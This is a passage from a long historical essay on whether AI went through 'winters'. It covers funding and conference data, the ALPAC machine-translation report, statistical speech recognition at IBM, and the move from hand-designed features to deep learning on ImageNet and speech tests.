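Britain probably had an AI winter in the 1970s, at least for basic research, because both funding and belief in AI fell there. For the United States the evidence is inconclusive, because Haigh's figures measure interest and the insiders' examples cover only a few projects. Neither the figures nor the examples suggest that research stopped. Hart himself moved to expert systems and became known for Prospector, a program for geology.

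### What fell after 1987

The later winter is much less disputed. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's column on those years in Communications of the ACM. Grants and openings for graduate students also became scarcer.

Mentions of AI in books fell more slowly but for longer, and were still falling in 2010. The phrase "expert systems", which was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, declined faster.

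The Turing Award is a less reliable guide because awards come long after the work they honour. The lack of awards for AI from 1995 to 2010 fits the story of a winter, but there were also none from 1976 to 1993, a period that includes the whole boom of the 1980s. The 2011 award, which ended the later gap, went to Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, largely for research he had published by 1988.

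### What grew in the meantime

Pearl's work is some of the best evidence that technical progress continued. Early AI systems mostly used logic, in which a statement is either true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but the rules for calculating it were arbitrary. From the mid-1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain knowledge using the laws of probability.

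A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has arrows coming from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. The probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,575 numbers, whereas a Bayesian network needs at most 160 if no variable has more than three parents. With that limit, the count grows only in proportion to the number of variables, though calculating with a large network can still be slow.

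Networks also handle some reasoning that is awkward to write as rules. Suppose a car has a flat battery on 10 percent of mornings and an empty tank on 10 percent, independently, and nothing else stops it from starting. If it fails to start, the chance of a flat battery rises to 53 percent. If the driver then sees that the tank is empty, the chance drops back to 10 percent, because the tank already explains the failure. A rule such as "if the car won't start, suspect the battery" doesn't account for the empty tank unless someone adds an exception.

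Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* came out in 1988, just as funding was falling. The AI researcher Stuart Russell writes that within a few years, leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach. Russell had a stake in that approach, but the success of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, supports his account. It appeared in 1995, close to the low point in conference attendance, and quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world.

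Russell and Norvig organised the subject around agents, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat is among the simplest agents. The most advanced agents weigh uncertain outcomes and choose the action with the best expected result, much as decision-makers do in economics. Students taught this way learned about a wider range of methods than those who had used the textbooks of the early 1980s, which covered only symbolic AI.

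Robotics changed direction too. SRI's robot Shakey had built a model of its surroundings and used it to plan before moving. Rodney Brooks argued that a robot should respond directly to the world, as insects do with their tiny brains. By the early 2000s, the company he founded with his students had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes.

Artificial life, the attempt to study evolution with self-copying programs, was one of the new ideas that led to less. It attracted great interest in the early 1990s and then faded as a unified field. Loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones, as Haigh argues, but that doesn't mean a winter is good for research. Pearl had started his work during the boom, and nobody knows what the missing graduate students would have done.

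Meanwhile, AI's place in computer science degrees became more secure. In 1988, a curriculum task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and in 1991 the ACM's next model degree recommended that every student study them, though for only nine lecture hours. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that many established AI academics left for other subjects.

The winter may also have been partly regional, since AI was growing in South Korea at the time. Haigh warns that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project.

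### Work under other names

Several of the measures that fell after 1987 depend on people using the name "artificial intelligence", which many companies and researchers avoided. In 1987 neural-network researchers started their own conference, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. When Wooldridge invited machine-learning specialists to help run the leading European AI conference in 2011, few were interested.

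In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture about AI as a brand, Haigh argues that whether a project was called AI depended more on its people, institutions and funders than on its technical content. ARPA, for example, counted its 1970s speech research as AI, while IBM did not count its own. A fall in the use of the name therefore overstates the fall in the work. During a boom, projects adopt the name to attract money, so the peak of 1986 was probably exaggerated as well.

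Renaming explains only part of the decline. Startups lost investors whatever they called their products, and students went without grants. But because of the renaming, counts of "AI" conferences or book mentions are a poor guide to whether the methods were improving.

Lighthill predicted that the field would split up, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He was largely right about the fragmentation. By the early 2010s AI researchers were attending about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision, where two general ones had once dominated. He was less right about the technical limits. In 1972 he thought the recognition of handwritten characters was completely out of reach, but by 1996 NCR was building it into cheque-reading machines.

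### How many winters there were

The number of winters depends on what one counts.

| Measure | 1970s | After 1987 | Winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| British funding for basic AI research | Fell after 1973 | No figures | At least one |
| Funding at leading American laboratories | Some projects lost support | Fell | One or two |
| SIGART membership | Nearly tripled from 1973 to 1978 | No figures | None known |
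| Attendance at AI conferences | No series | Fell until about 1999 | One |
| Mentions of AI in books | Rose | Fell by more than two-thirds by 2010 | One |
| Turing Awards for AI | None from 1976 to 1993 | None from 1995 to 2010 | Two, one of them during the boom |
| Place in the ACM's model degree | Grew | Grew | None |
| AI funding and publications in South Korea | No figures | Rose until the early 1990s | None known |

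In the table, funding at the leading laboratories shows two winters, which a forecaster who believes in a regular cycle could cite as support. The broader measures show one winter at most, and they are closer to what people usually mean when they predict a general collapse in AI.

### The data that would settle it

Haigh calls his figures a first step. He suspects that counts of students, researchers and publications would show AI steadily becoming an established profession through the 1970s and 1980s, but he has not compiled them.

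The most useful missing figures for settling the dispute about the 1970s are AI grants by year, funder and laboratory, adjusted for inflation. If the National Science Foundation and other sponsors replaced the money ARPA withdrew, Haigh is right that there was no general American winter. If total funding fell by a third and stayed low until 1980, the insiders are right that there was one, even though SIGART's membership nearly tripled. Someone would need to read the project descriptions to compile these figures, since the titles may not mention AI.

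To avoid the same problem in the 1990s, a historian could take everyone who gave a paper at the main AI conferences in 1985 and trace their jobs, grants and publications until 1999, whatever they called their work. A matching sample of new doctoral students would show how many people never entered the field.

Even these figures would not show whether the technology itself had stalled. Judging that would require scores on the same task over many years, such as the error rate of speech recognisers on a fixed set of recordings.

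## From hand-written rules to statistics in speech and translation

Speech recognition and machine translation have unusually long records, and in both fields methods that learn from data replaced hand-written rules. Sutton used speech as one of his examples of a stalled method and its successor. The example works only if performance had stalled under the old method and the recovery came from the new method rather than from cheaper computers or larger collections of text.

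### What ALPAC measured

By 1963 three American agencies, including the Department of Defense, had funded machine translation research for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work, more than it spent in a year on all its translation.

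Translation programs of the time combined a dictionary with rules of grammar. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) includes samples of their translations of a Russian article about space biology. Russian has one word for both "cell" and "cage" and another for both "tissue" and "fabric", and an Air Force system translated the Russian for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Another system printed several meanings for the reader to choose from, as in "sun/sunny/solar activity".

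The committee drew on a test in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the unedited output of the Air Force's computer, and that computer's output corrected by an editor. The table shows how much worse people did with the two computer versions than with the human translation.

| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
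| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing brought machine translations closer to the quality of human ones but eliminated the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations took 109 days on average and cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, charged $16 per 1,000 English words and promised 50 pages in 15 days. It had 4,000 translators under contract and needed only about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC concluded that there was no shortage of translators and no prospect of useful machine translation.

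This verdict concerned usefulness at one moment and did not show that progress had levelled off. The committee did make one comparison over time, noting that sentences from a 1954 demonstration read better than the output of ten years later. But the 1954 program had worked on simple or selected sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The old and new programs were not tested on the same text, so we can't tell from the comparison whether they had improved.

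ALPAC still recommended government funding for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science, and for practical aids to human translators. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for the scientific part, more than the roughly $2 million a year that the government had been spending on machine translation and related work.

The cuts evidently went further than the committee had proposed. Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded language-processing research at the time was on full machine translation, so sponsors who gave up on translation had little else in the field to support. A year after the committee reported, Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions had translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, adds that research did not stop at once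 and some projects continued, notably at Wayne State University.

For translation, then, the evidence of a slump in funding is much better than the evidence of a plateau in performance.

### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In 1960 the psychologist and computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider expected significant speech recognition by 1965, according to a later article in Communications of the ACM. Little progress had been made by 1969, when Pierce attacked the field in a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", to an acoustics journal.

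*Whither Speech Recognition?* (古井, 2015), an article named after Pierce's letter, summarises his main argument. People hear only a small part of what others say and guess the rest. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce inferred that general speech recognition would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that researchers were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years, until a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

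In 1971 DARPA nevertheless launched a large programme on speech understanding. Most participants compared sounds with stored templates and applied hand-written rules. Jim and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, instead built their system, Dragon, around a statistical method, the hidden Markov model. Histories of the programme usually single out Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, but Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group, thought Dragon was clearly the best.

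At the 1984 panel on AI's prospects, an audience member remembered the programme as a failure that led to cuts, but Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that it was declared a success because it had "met its goals". He thought those goals were easy, judging by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser has to choose between at each point. He calculated a perplexity of 2 for DARPA's task and 7 for IBM's first task. Jelinek was a rival writing more than thirty years later, so his ranking of the systems needs some caution. But his account shows that a statistical recogniser was already competing with the rule-based ones by the mid-1970s, before anyone could have established that the rules had reached a limit.

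### How a hidden Markov model recognises speech

IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and it expected speech recognition to need a lot of computing power. Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell, joined the new group for the summer of 1972 and stayed. Only four of the group's members knew anything about speech.

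The group treated recognition as a problem of decoding a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The computer first turns a recording into a string of labels, one for each hundredth of a second, from a set of 200 typical sounds. It then looks for the word sequence W that best explains the labels A, which is the one with the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the acoustic probability, is the chance that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. The second, the language probability, is the chance that anyone would say those words.

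A hidden Markov model supplies the first factor. It represents a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each sound. In each time slice, the current state produces a label, and the model then either stays in that state, which allows for slow speech, or moves on to the next. A program uses recordings to estimate the probabilities of each label and of staying or moving on. The states are "hidden" because the computer has only the labels and must infer which states could have produced them.

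Suppose somebody says "I will write the letter" but mumbles the end of "write", so that it might be "ride". To keep the arithmetic short, take only three time slices at the end of the word, which the computer has labelled *vowel*, *vowel*, *d*. Both words end with a vowel state followed by a consonant state, and these invented probabilities apply:

- Each state is equally likely to stay or to move on, so each step has a probability of 0.5.
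- The vowel state produces the label *vowel* with probability 0.9.
- The consonant state produces the label *vowel* with probability 0.1.
- The consonant state produces the label *d* with probability 0.3 in "write" and 0.6 in "ride".

The vowel may have lasted for two slices or for one, and the model adds up both possibilities:

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) × P(*d*) = 0.225 × P(*d*)

That gives 0.0675 for "write" and 0.135 for "ride". Going by the sound alone, the computer would choose the wrong word.

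For the language probability, IBM used *trigrams*, which predict each word from the two before it. For example, "write" might follow "I will" with probability 0.004, "the" might follow "will write" with probability 0.2, and "letter" might follow "write the" with probability 0.02. The product is 0.000016. If "ride" replaced "write", the three probabilities might be 0.001, 0.2 and 0.0001.

| | "I will write the letter" | "I will ride the letter" |
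|---|---|---|
| Acoustic probability | 0.0675 | 0.135 |
| Language probability | 0.000016 | 0.00000002 |
| Product | 0.00000108 | 0.0000000027 |

The product favours "write" by 400 to 1. The other words sound the same in both sentences, so they don't affect the choice.

Pierce was right that a speech recogniser has to guess from context, but counts of neighbouring words supplied much of the context he thought only a native speaker's understanding could provide.

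A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and even a text of 100 million words contains less than a thousandth of them. If a trigram never appeared in the training text, a simple count would give it a probability of zero, and the computer could never recognise a sentence containing it. IBM solved this by blending the trigram's frequency with the frequencies of word pairs and single words, which are rarely zero.

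### The 5,000-word system

Until about 1978 IBM's group tested its methods on an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." It then turned to real sentences from the company's internal correspondence. The result was Tangora, a 1984 system with a 5,000-word vocabulary, named after a champion typist. Users had to read sentences aloud with a pause after every word, and the system had to be trained separately for each user.

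Accounts of the system's speed conflict. Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM column that a mainframe worked overnight on each sentence, but Jelinek writes that the group had promised IBM's management essentially real-time performance by 1984 and achieved it by combining specialised processors. The two accounts may describe different versions. If Jelinek is right, the shortage of computing power had eased by 1984, several years before most language researchers adopted his methods.

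By Jelinek's own account, his group at IBM used trigrams partly because a linguist who had offered to "just make a little grammar" for its speech recogniser never did. The group thought trigrams crude and was sure that a proper grammatical approach would work better, despite Jelinek's famous joke that the recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. In 1987 the group commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand, so that a program could learn grammar from examples. It also tried to use parts of speech to improve its predictions, without success. The group kept the trigrams because the alternatives it tried gave too little benefit for the trouble.

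Few outsiders were convinced at first. Bob Moore, who worked on formal grammars, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the approach could not be useful. He says in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he began to change his mind about five years later, after seeing Jelinek often at DARPA's technology meetings. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist at Brown, later said that he and many others had followed a "false track" in believing that the mathematics behind computational linguistics was logic (Brown University, 2011).

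IBM did not call this work AI, so the visible record of "AI" research on speech in those years was DARPA's programme and the cuts that followed.

### The common-task method

DARPA's meetings mattered because the agency had changed how it judged research. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the change to the late 1980s. Until then AI researchers had mostly assessed progress as other scientists do, through peer review and argument about theories. Funders had grown frustrated with this, and the US government moved the field towards measurable tasks of military and commercial interest. This arrangement, now often known as the common-task method, works as follows:

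1. An organiser collects recordings with correct transcripts and gives most of them to every team as training data.
2. The teams build their systems.
3. The organiser has all the systems transcribe the same new recordings and scores them with one formula.
4. The contest takes place again, usually every year or so, and researchers compare methods in between.

In speech recognition the usual score is the *word error rate*:

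(substitutions + omissions + insertions) / number of words spoken

If someone says "show all ships in port" and the computer writes "show tall ships in the port", it has substituted one word and inserted another. That makes two errors in five words, or 40 percent.

Jelinek helped make the contests possible. In 1987 he persuaded DARPA that the United States needed large shared collections of language data, and the effort led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) ranks Jelinek's role in spreading the competitive evaluation of algorithms above his technical contributions.

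DARPA's official tests of speech recognition between 1988 and 2003 began with people reading sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tests used vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, then news broadcasts and telephone conversations. The best systems eventually got fewer than one word in ten wrong on read speech, but in 2003 they still got clearly more than one in ten wrong on telephone conversations.

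The results therefore do not form a single curve. While error rates fell on one task, the organisers were introducing a harder one, where error rates started much higher. An average over all tasks could have looked flat while every system was improving, and a flat score on an old task might just mean that teams had stopped working on it. To identify a plateau, a forecaster has to follow one task at a time and check that teams were still trying to improve on it.

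Even with these scores, experts disagreed about whether the field was stuck. Two papers published in 1995 estimated that speech recognisers' error rates were about ten times those of people and argued that small improvements would close the gap. Levinson (1995) replied in *Speech recognition technology* that the gap was much larger and that closing it would take a revolution in thinking. Small improvements were enough for the dictation software of the late 1990s. The larger gains after 2009 came with neural networks, which still learned from recordings as the earlier systems had, so each side could claim some support.

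### Translation returns

In the late 1980s IBM's researchers applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the computer looks for the English sentence E with the largest value of P(F | E) × P(E). For the first factor, a program uses a large collection of sentences and their translations to estimate how often a given English word corresponds to each French one. The second factor is a language probability like the one in speech recognition. Nobody has to write a dictionary or grammar rules. The group presented the approach in 1988 and published the full mathematics in 1993.

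This avoided an obstacle that had seemed decisive in the 1960s. Victor Yngve of MIT, whom ALPAC quotes, said that translation research had come up against a "semantic barrier" and would succeed only when machines could understand what they were translating. He was convinced that automatic translation would one day be feasible, but thought it was "anybody's guess" when. A statistical system trained on enough translations could often use the neighbouring words to choose "cells" over "cages" in a biology text, without understanding the text in Yngve's sense.

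Neural networks replaced the statistical systems in the mid-2010s. The neural networks also learned from pairs of translated sentences, so translation has changed method twice, first from rules to data and then from one data-driven method to another.

### What the statistical methods had to wait for

Liberman describes Jelinek's method as a return to the approach that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced in 1948. Working speech recognisers followed in the mid-1970s. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, cites an analysis of 16,500 papers that dates the shift to statistical methods in computational linguistics to 1988, and Haigh puts these methods in the mainstream by about 1992. They therefore became mainstream some forty years after Shannon's theory and about fifteen years after the first working recognisers.

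Part of the delay came from researchers' doubts about statistical models. The linguist Noam Chomsky had already persuaded many of them to give up such models when he wrote in the late 1960s that the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless" notion. Researchers he had not persuaded still faced practical obstacles.

Text was scarce before the web. In the early 1980s, researchers thought one million words was a large collection. But IBM had 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges, according to Communications of the ACM. By 1993 many laboratories had hundreds of millions of words. Computers became much cheaper over the same years, and DARPA's contests let outsiders see that the statistical method worked.

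The AI winter may also have helped the shift to statistical methods. Church, who took part in the shift, recalls that after the funding cuts of the late 1980s, people were receptive to an approach that promised modest but reliable results. If so, the cuts hastened a change of method. That would fit the view that a stall makes researchers more willing to try a rival method, although in this case the stall was in funding and the rival method already existed.

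Someone watching in 1980 could have identified statistical methods as the successor to hand-written rules. Predicting when they would take over would have been harder, because the timing depended on paperwork from a lawsuit and a change of policy at DARPA as well as the price of computers.

### Church's pendulum

Church helped to lead the turn to statistics, and later worried that it had gone too far. He describes the history as a swing between *empiricism*, which relies on data, and *rationalism*, which relies on theories of language and thought:

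- 1950s: empiricism, with Shannon among its leaders
- 1970s: rationalism, with Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky
- 1990s: empiricism again, at IBM and Bell Labs
- 2010s: "A Return to Rationalism?"

On this reading, the 1990s revived an earlier method. The statisticians succeeded by picking "low hanging fruit", the patterns between neighbouring words. Trigram models cannot capture patterns between words that are further apart. In "The letters that the director signed yesterday were lost", the verb has to agree with "letters", but a trigram model choosing between "was" and "were" can use only "signed yesterday". Church argued that once the easy gains ran out, researchers would need the linguistics that their textbooks had dropped. He expected translation systems to make more and more use of "richer linguistic representations".

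He also thought Pierce deserved to be taken more seriously. Pierce had written that pattern matching was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science". He meant this as a criticism, but it was a fair forecast of the next forty years. Pierce had also objected that good laboratory scores collapse when conditions change, and a 1993 review of speech technology still found much higher error rates in real use.

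The pendulum has been a poor forecast, since the field moved further towards learning from data in the 2010s. Four dates, one of them still in the future when Church drew the curve, are little evidence of a cycle. He fitted the line for the rise of empiricism to data, but admits that he drew the swings "to make a point". Church was right that trigrams were limited, but wrong about what would replace them. Neural networks can use words much further back than a trigram can, without anyone supplying a grammar. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) still see a field whose fashions have changed "again and again", which is a safer claim because it doesn't predict the next change.

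His complaint about scores is better supported. Koch and Peterson conclude that contests helped AI advance quickly but discouraged work on other approaches by rewarding accuracy alone. A single score can therefore make a plateau easy to see while leaving fewer people working on the method that might end it.

### How much credit the new method deserves

The history of speech recognition moderately supports the replacement view. Statistical recognisers outperformed rule-based ones, they had been available for years in a less developed form, and prominent opponents changed their minds after seeing results. But this history does not establish that progress had been flat for a long time beforehand. Regular scoring on shared recordings began only around the time that statistical methods were winning, so nobody properly measured the rule-based systems while they were the leading method. The history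 of translation gives weaker support, because two decades of scarce funding could explain slow progress whatever method researchers used.

The change of method also coincided with growth in data and computing power, and its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Another 100 million words of text would improve a trigram model a great deal but add little to hand-written rules. By that argument, the new method allowed researchers to benefit from cheaper computers, as Sutton maintains, but would have achieved very little if it had been introduced in 1960.

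Some of these claims can still be tested. If Harpy and other rule-based systems were run on DARPA's later recordings and showed steady improvement from year to year, the supposed plateau would not be real. If they came close to the statistical systems when given the computers of 1992, computing power would deserve most of the credit. If Dragon beat its rule-based rivals on the same recordings with the computers of 1975, that would support the replacement view. Jelinek's opinion also supports that view, but test scores would be stronger evidence.

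## From hand-designed features to deep learning

Researchers lost interest in neural networks twice, around 1970 and again in the 1990s, before the networks came to dominate speech and image recognition. Both times the sceptics had good evidence that existing networks performed poorly, but they wrongly concluded that the approach had little future. The case is therefore useful for testing whether stagnation means that a method is a dead end. It is also better documented than the turn to statistics, because teams had competed on shared image-recognition tests since 2005, several years before deep learning arrived.

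### What a perceptron cannot compute

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine that the US military funded. According to Communications of the ACM, a 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and switches its output on if the total is above zero. After a mistake, a simple procedure shifts the weights towards the right answer. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) reproduces a 1962 theorem that if weights that work exist, this procedure always finds such weights after a limited number of mistakes.

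For some tasks they don't exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and the simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the constant, a perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Off | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 and 0 | On | w₁ + b > 0 |
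| 0 and 1 | On | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Off | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "on" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two "off" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no weights work. A perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right.

One hidden layer, between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. It needs two units:

- *Either* switches on when the inputs add up to more than 0.5.
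- *Both* switches on when they add up to more than 1.5.

The output unit subtracts *both* from *either* and switches on if the result is more than 0.5. The result is 0 − 0 = 0 with no 1s, 1 − 0 = 1 with a single 1, and 1 − 1 = 0 with two 1s, so the network computes exclusive-or.

So the proof applies only to networks with one layer of weights. But many computer scientists came to see the whole approach as discredited, and Haigh finds that AI textbooks did not discuss it by the 1980s. They had a better reason for doubt than the proof, because in 1969 there was no established way for a network with several layers to learn its own weights. In the example above, a person chose the hidden units' weights.

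### Back-propagation and the years on the margins

Back-propagation solved that problem. After the network has classified a training example, the procedure works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

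Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, but others had found it earlier. A reading list from Bau Lab, a university research group, credits Seppo Linnainmaa (1970) and Paul Werbos (1981). The central idea existed within about a year of *Perceptrons*, but Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors accumulate in calculations, a field where few AI researchers would have looked.

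By 1989 the objection about what networks can represent was also much weaker, because mathematicians had proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as required, given enough units. Yet neural networks stayed marginal for another two decades.

The remaining difficulty was training. Back-propagation multiplies together one slope for each layer. In a common type of unit with an S-shaped response, the slope is never more than 0.25. If the connecting weights are all 1, a correction that passes back through nine such units shrinks to less than four millionths of its original size, so the early layers barely learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991.

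Neural networks did succeed on small problems with plenty of data. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs worked on recognising handwritten digits, using ZIP codes supplied by the US Postal Service, and designed special chips for the task. The problem was small because there are only ten digits, although people write them in many ways. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped create the system that NCR later put into its cheque readers.

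Much of the research happened outside the leading AI laboratories. Rumelhart worked in psychology, and the neural-network specialists at Manchester University, where Haigh was a student, had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence.

After a burst of interest in the mid-1990s, neural networks went out of fashion again. Many researchers preferred support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. In Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was sceptical of neural networks, recalls a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chances of acceptance at NIPS, the neural-network researchers' own conference.

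Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber persisted. They worked hard on learning from unlabelled data, but this brought little success on the tests that other researchers cared about. At about the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, tell this story in a later reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

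### How hand-designed features worked

The vision systems these reviewers preferred also learned from data, but only in their final stage. Engineers first decided what the learning program would measure.

The most successful measurements, SIFT and HOG, were counts of edge directions. A program divides the picture into small blocks and finds the direction in which brightness changes most at each pixel, and how strongly it changes. It then adds up the changes in each block by direction. A block that contains the side of a door, for example, has a large total for one direction and small totals for the rest. These totals stay much the same if the door moves by a pixel or two, even though the individual pixel values may change completely.

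A typical system then compared each local pattern with, say, 4,000 standard ones and counted how often each occurred in different parts of the picture. A support vector machine learned from labelled examples which counts indicated a cat or a bus. Engineers could improve the measurements, add new ones or average several systems. NEC's winning system in the first ImageNet contest averaged six models that used different features.

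### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

The contest gave every team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and it made an error if none was correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning error rates up to 2014, and the last two rates come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

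| Year | Winning error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Deep network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Deep network |

A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017 because the best systems had so little room left to improve.

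In 2012 the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The scores suggest a plateau followed by a jump, but only weakly, because they cover just three years and the test changed each year. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and made further changes in 2012.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors also tested their network on the 2010 photographs, which allows a cleaner comparison. The winner that year had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the best later published result with hand-designed features was 25.7 percent. AlexNet's error rate was 17.0 percent. Methods using hand-designed features were still improving and had eliminated about 9 percent of the errors since the contest, but AlexNet eliminated a third of those that remained.

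AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 percent when trained only on the contest's own data. This is a fairer figure than the 15.3 percent often quoted as its winning result, because that entry included networks trained on extra images.

### A plateau in object detection

The clearest claim of a plateau made at the time concerns object detection, in which a program must also draw a box around each object it finds. The standard test, PASCAL VOC, had 20 kinds of object and was scored by mean average precision, which is high when a system finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote that performance had "plateaued in the last few years". They described progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining systems and making minor changes to successful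 methods.

Their own system, R-CNN, worked in four steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to a standard size.
3. A network with AlexNet's design turns the region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A support vector machine for each kind of object uses these numbers to score the region.

PASCAL had too few labelled pictures to train such a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it to classify ImageNet photographs and then adjusted it on PASCAL. The adjustment added 8 points to the score.

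| System | Score on PASCAL VOC 2010 |
|---|---|
| Deformable part models, the popular older method | 33.4% |
| Amsterdam's system, with the same proposed regions as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous leader | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with a correction to the boxes | 53.7% |

Amsterdam's system and R-CNN considered the same image regions, so the features account for most of the 15-point gap between them, measured before R-CNN corrected its bounding boxes. But R-CNN had also learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, so the gap doesn't reflect the difference in method alone.

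The older systems differ by seven points, which suggests that the plateau was not completely flat and that hand-designed features still had some room to improve. Girshick and colleagues were also introducing a replacement, so they had reason to stress the old method's limits. Still, R-CNN's gain over the previous best system was larger than that system's gain over deformable part models.

### Telephone conversations

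Speech recognition moved to deep networks before image recognition did. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that most earlier systems used Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves, to measure how well each short stretch of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. The new systems kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network.

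Seide, Li and Yu used deep neural networks to reduce the word error rate on a set of recorded phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011). The networks had up to nine hidden layers and learned from more than 300 hours of speech (Seide, Li and colleagues, *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*, 2011).

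*Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports that the error rate on Switchboard, another test made up of phone calls, fell from 23.6 to 17.0 percent. Deep networks with wide enough layers also did better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, so the gain did not come only from making the model bigger.

These comparisons exaggerate how much the best systems had improved. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that Cambridge University had already reached an error rate of 19.3 percent on Switchboard in 2000 through "careful engineering". The early deep network made only about 12 percent fewer errors than that.

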